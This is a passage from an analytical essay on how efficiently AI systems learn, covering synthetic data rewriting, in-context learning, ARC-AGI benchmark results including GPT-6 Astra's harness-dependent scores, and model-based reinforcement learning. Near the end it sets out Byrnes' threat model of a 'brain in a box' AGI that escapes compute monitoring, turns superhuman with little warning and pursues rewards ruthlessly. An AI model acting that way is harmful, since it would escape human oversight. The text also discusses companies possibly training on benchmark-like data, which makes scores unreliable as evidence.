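Another approach is to have a language model rewrite each document many times. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) got a gain of 1.48 times from 32 rewrites of each document, and 1.8 times when they instead inserted generated explanations between the parts of the original. But a version of Llama 3.1, trained on some 15 trillion tokens, wrote these additions. A model trained only on the team's 200 million tokens could not follow instructions reliably enough to write them. The team is optimistic that a model trained with enough data and computing power could rewrite its own training text, but testing this was too expensive.

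These methods may also be too slow at full scale. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that repeated data works best with small batches. Adding more chips doesn't speed up small-batch training much, because each update has to wait for the one before. Extrapolating from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years to get close to its best result. Companies would presumably stop training earlier and accept a worse result.

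The savings from size and from better training overlap, since the q0 models already had 18 parameters for every token. Multiplying 8.5 by 12.9 therefore counts part of the gain twice, and even the resulting factor of about 110 would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to more than 450-fold. Researchers have worked seriously on this for only a couple of years, so a tenfold gain is impressive, but it is still far from human training efficiency.

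### Learning from the prompt

Amodei's better argument is that a model trained inefficiently can still learn efficiently afterwards. He told Patel that models are very good at learning and adapting within a context of a million tokens.

A network with fixed weights can still learn new tasks because the documents it was pretrained on are so varied. Suppose one document lists the sizes and prices of some houses. The model can't have memorised these houses, but it can predict the next price better if it works out from the earlier entries how price depends on size. Other documents use invented notation or follow a story's made-up rules, and the same approach helps there too. Training therefore adjusts the weights towards general procedures for finding patterns in the preceding text. When the model later gets a new task, these procedures stay fixed, and what it learns about the task exists only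 in the temporary values it computes as it reads. Amodei remembers seeing GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, do the house-price exercise, though he describes the results as "not great".

Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect. Before training a model on language, they trained it on sequences of grids whose cells changed according to a hidden rule, different for each sequence. The model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule. It then learned ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and training first on the grids helped more than training first on ten times as much web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when they reset the attention layers, which use information from earlier tokens. Wang (2026), in *From Few-Shot Learning to Data-Efficient Intelligence*, describes a proof that networks of this kind can in principle carry out the algorithms researchers had designed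 for learning from a few examples. We still need tests to find out whether a particular model has learned to do so.

Patel asked why AI companies build so many RL environments, which are practice versions of tasks such as using Slack, if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that Anthropic isn't trying to teach every skill, just as nobody pretrains a model on every possible sentence. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. Amodei expects RL to generalise better too as companies move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

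The analogy is reasonable, but so far the spending fits Patel's view at least as well. In his essay, he mentions job advertisements for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. If training on some office tasks carried over well to the rest, companies shouldn't need hundreds of experts for each new task. But they might still pay experts to make a model more reliable at work it can already do, so the spending doesn't show which view is right.

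How much a model can learn without changing its weights, and how long that learning lasts, matter more than Sutton's objection that the weights never change. Amodei describes in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee hears and reads about 2 million words in six months of full-time work, which would fill only two contexts of a million tokens. But an agent's context also has to hold its own attempts and everything its tools return, which can fill it much faster. Patel said that context lengths grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed in roughly the same range since, and that people found models worse at using very long contexts. Amodei regards this as an engineering problem of training models on longer contexts and finding enough memory to run them.

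What a model learns in its context lasts only if it is stored somewhere else. Patel suggested that AI has advanced quickly in programming because the code is a record of what has been learned, and he doubted that many other jobs have one. Amodei answered that a model can learn from one reading of such a record what would take a new employee six months. For video editing, he would have the model study past interviews and the history of edits, and question the staff. That might work for anything people can write down or explain. But Patel rates models about seven out of ten at choosing clips from a transcript, and he complains that he has no lasting way to help them improve.

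### Reaching AGI without human efficiency

Amodei thinks broad training and in-context learning may together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", without continual learning. He isn't sure of this, but he expects the two methods at least to generate trillions of dollars in revenue. He put the chance of reaching the "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take only one to three years. His main technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He also gave continual learning a good chance of being solved within a year or two.

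Under ARC Prize's definition, a system that learns less efficiently than humans is not AGI. Under the economic definition, the answer depends on how much of people's work a company can foresee. Patel grants that a lot of office work is common enough to train for, and that AI companies' revenue shows how valuable this is. But he thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote the essay.

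For those jobs, Patel says, the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This plan isn't circular, because researchers don't need to learn as efficiently as a child to discover how a child does it, and models trained on the whole literature can try many ideas. In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up his company's work by 15 to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier.

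The plan is most convincing for training efficiency. An experiment like q0 uses a fixed dataset and produces one number, so an automated researcher can tell whether an idea worked and try another. Continual learning is harder to improve this way. To find out whether a system gets better at a job over six months, somebody has to run it for six months or find a shorter test that reliably predicts the result.

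## What tests of learning from little experience show

Testing how quickly a system learns a single new task takes minutes. Chollet has been designing such tests since 2019, and ARC Prize has published three generations of them. Language models took five years to do well on the first generation and less than six months to do well on the third.

### Two generations of puzzles

Scores on the original grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison (2024)). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing costs. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

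OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, which started a dispute about whether the model was working out new rules or relying on that training. In OpenAI's defence, ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, and the scored puzzles were private, each with its own rule. But people took the test without practice, and there was no score for a version of o3 without this training, so nobody could tell how much it had helped.

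ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The version of o3 that OpenAI released that April scored 3%, against 60% for the average person, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Later models did much better, but ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles partly explains the improvement. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. As evidence, ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The model's training data clearly included ARC puzzles, but we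 can't tell how much they raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that act with a purpose. They also tried to make every game new. They treated two games as too alike if a program that could play both was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

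ARC Prize tested its candidate games on 486 members of the public, with about ten people playing each game. It says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, but an ordinary person would not finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

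The score for each level compares the number of actions an AI system took with the number a person took:

level score = (person's actions ÷ AI's actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The person was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize later switched to the median of the players who completed the level, because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. It estimated that this and a smaller change raised scores by about half a percentage point. But systems were then scoring under 1%, and the easier baseline could matter more for a system that plays well.

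Squaring gives a slow success almost the same score as a failure, but it doesn't explain the first results. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the person did, so every level the system completes earns at least 4% of that level's full score. A system with a total of 0.5% can therefore have completed at most an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily.

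### From under 1% to 99.9%

| Model | Score on ARC Prize's standard set-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to find out why two of the weaker models failed. The models usually noticed what an action did but not how it could help them win. What they had learned in pretraining was sometimes a handicap. They often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. It never gave up that theory in the second level, which required it to push objects and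 match shapes.

Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, kept notes in a compact notation it invented for each game. The notes recorded where things were, how they affected one another and which moves to make in what order. So Astra built a small world model and planned with it. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions, at least in games this small and predictable.

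Astra has two very different scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what information carries over from one request to the next. On the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The second harness used OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. Astra's best score on the second harness was 99.9%, and it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

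OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the higher figure, and many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, and admits that the site's early coverage got this wrong. According to intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, the scorecard estimated that Sol would get around 30% with the other harness, so Astra is far ahead with either harness.

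The second harness seems the fairer way to measure how efficiently a system learns. A person remembers what they were thinking a move ago, and keeping Astra's reasoning gives it no information about the game. ARC Prize mainly worries that people who build harnesses will put game strategies into them. One harness, built at Duke University around a few of the public games, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, uses general features that any developer can switch on. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, but it now publishes both scores.

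With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI, because it thought that even a system that could finish a game would need to explore more than a person does. Instead, leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

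### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet guessed that a leading model would master it in about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted it. Astra took about half that time. In a statement quoted in the replies to intenex, Chollet wrote that progress was "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and would "surprise a lot of people". Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought forward his AGI forecast.

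He did not say that AGI had arrived. According to the software vendor Beam AI, he noted that benchmark scores were all anyone had so far. His co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after the result. Its games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of what people learn to do. They also cover very few of the human skills that ARC Prize's definition requires an AGI to be able to learn.

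Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had a similar reaction. He has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he writes that seeing Astra build them was "extraordinarily" vindicating. But he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Nobody had yet tested Astra on such tasks, but his guess is reasonable because most jobs lack the clear signal a player gets when a game level is complete.

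### What the action count leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 measures within-task efficiency, so it doesn't count anything learned before the game began, whether during Astra's enormous training or the human player's childhood. Chollet's own formula would count the relevant part of both. Limiting the games to basic knowledge is meant to make the comparison roughly fair, but a model may also have practised on similar games.

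*ARC-AGI-3* says the official leaderboard should cover only systems not specially prepared for the benchmark. ARC Prize can't inspect companies' training data, so it can only keep most of the games private and make them unlike the public ones. In February 2026, Chollet warned that scores would "go up fast" if the big companies targeted the new benchmark as they had the previous one. ARC Prize has reported nothing about Astra like the colour code that revealed Gemini's preparation, but a model could practise on invented games without leaving such an obvious trace. If OpenAI did train Astra this way, the result would be weaker evidence of how it handles something wholly unfamiliar.

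Only moves count, so a system can also reason for as long as it likes between them. Astra needs less experience than a person, but for now it costs far more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

### Learning from scratch

All these models went through huge amounts of training first. Some researchers have tried to build systems that learn efficiently from the start, most successfully with model-based reinforcement learning. A model-based agent uses its experience to learn a world model, then plans or practises inside it, so it can generate many simulated attempts from a few real ones.

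EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns to play Atari games from little experience, starting with no knowledge of them. Before each move, it samples several possible actions, uses its world model to predict where they lead, and devotes most of its remaining computation to the promising ones. It also uses its improved model to learn again from old experience. After 100,000 steps in each game, about two hours of play, its median score across the games was 1.29 times the human baseline, and its mean score was 2.43 times the baseline.

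Despite its good average score, EfficientZero V2 does poorly in games that need long exploration before the first reward. A world model is little help until the agent has found something worth planning for, whereas people can guess that a key opens a door. Agent57 got through such games with a built-in reward for exploring, but it needed tens of billions of frames, while EfficientZero V2 had 400,000.

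Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. It was trained to predict the next moments of video from the player's mouse and keyboard actions, and then practised inside the simulation that these predictions produced. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the real game without having played it during training. Getting a diamond takes thousands of decisions in the right order. Dreamer 4 also did better than earlier agents that had used 100 times as much data.

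It also learned most of what actions do when only 100 of the 2,500 hours came with a record of the keys pressed. This is encouraging for LeCun's hope that a system can learn how the world works mainly by watching. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, and a newcomer to Minecraft needs far less.

Byrnes objects to counting only real experience. If a chess program needed 100 real games to learn the rules and then played 40 million simulated ones, he would still regard the 40 million as the important number. People can also replay events in their heads, but they mostly stop paying attention to the world while they do, so imagination takes up some of their time rather than adding millions of extra lifetimes. This is a good objection if the aim is to compare machines with brains, but for a robot that breaks when it falls, the number of real attempts is what matters.

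### Could a brain-like algorithm run on a gaming computer?

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a form of model-based RL that nobody has discovered yet and that is far better than EfficientZero or Dreamer. He guesses that, with the right algorithm, "one consumer gaming GPU" (a graphics chip) could run an AGI at human speed and even train it from scratch. His case rests more on his estimate of how much computation the brain does than on sample efficiency.

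Byrnes argued in 2025 that such a "brain in a box in a basement" would be dangerous. A small group could build it without a data centre, so governments could not control it by monitoring or restricting large stocks of chips. The approach might look unimportant until somebody found the last missing ideas. The system might then become superhuman after very little further research, leaving almost no time to prepare. Byrnes also expects it to be harder to make safe than a language model. Language models get much of their behaviour from imitating people, whereas this system would learn mainly by pursuing rewards, and he thinks it would by default do so ruthlessly.

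Nearly all the known ways to learn from less data use more computation. EfficientZero V2 searches before every move and keeps reanalysing old games. Dreamer 4 has to train a large video model before it can practise, and q0 went over its text 960 times. Lee and colleagues' training on grids is an exception because it saved both data and computation, but the saving was less than twofold. If this pattern holds, a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need more computing power to train than today's models do, and governments could still notice it in advance. Running the trained system might take much less computing power, because companies can make a finished model far smaller than the one they first trained.

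The brain's size is another reason to doubt that a gaming computer would be enough. A top gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory holds about 64 billion parameters at four bits each, while the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, more than 1,500 times as many. Byrnes accepts that treating the brain as an enormous language model could explain people's efficiency, but he doesn't believe that explanation. Brains keep learning throughout life, don't learn by pure imitation, and have circuits that look nothing like a language model's. These differences make an undiscovered algorithm plausible, but they don't show that it would need so little hardware. The brain, which runs on 20 watts, is the only known example of a learner that efficient.
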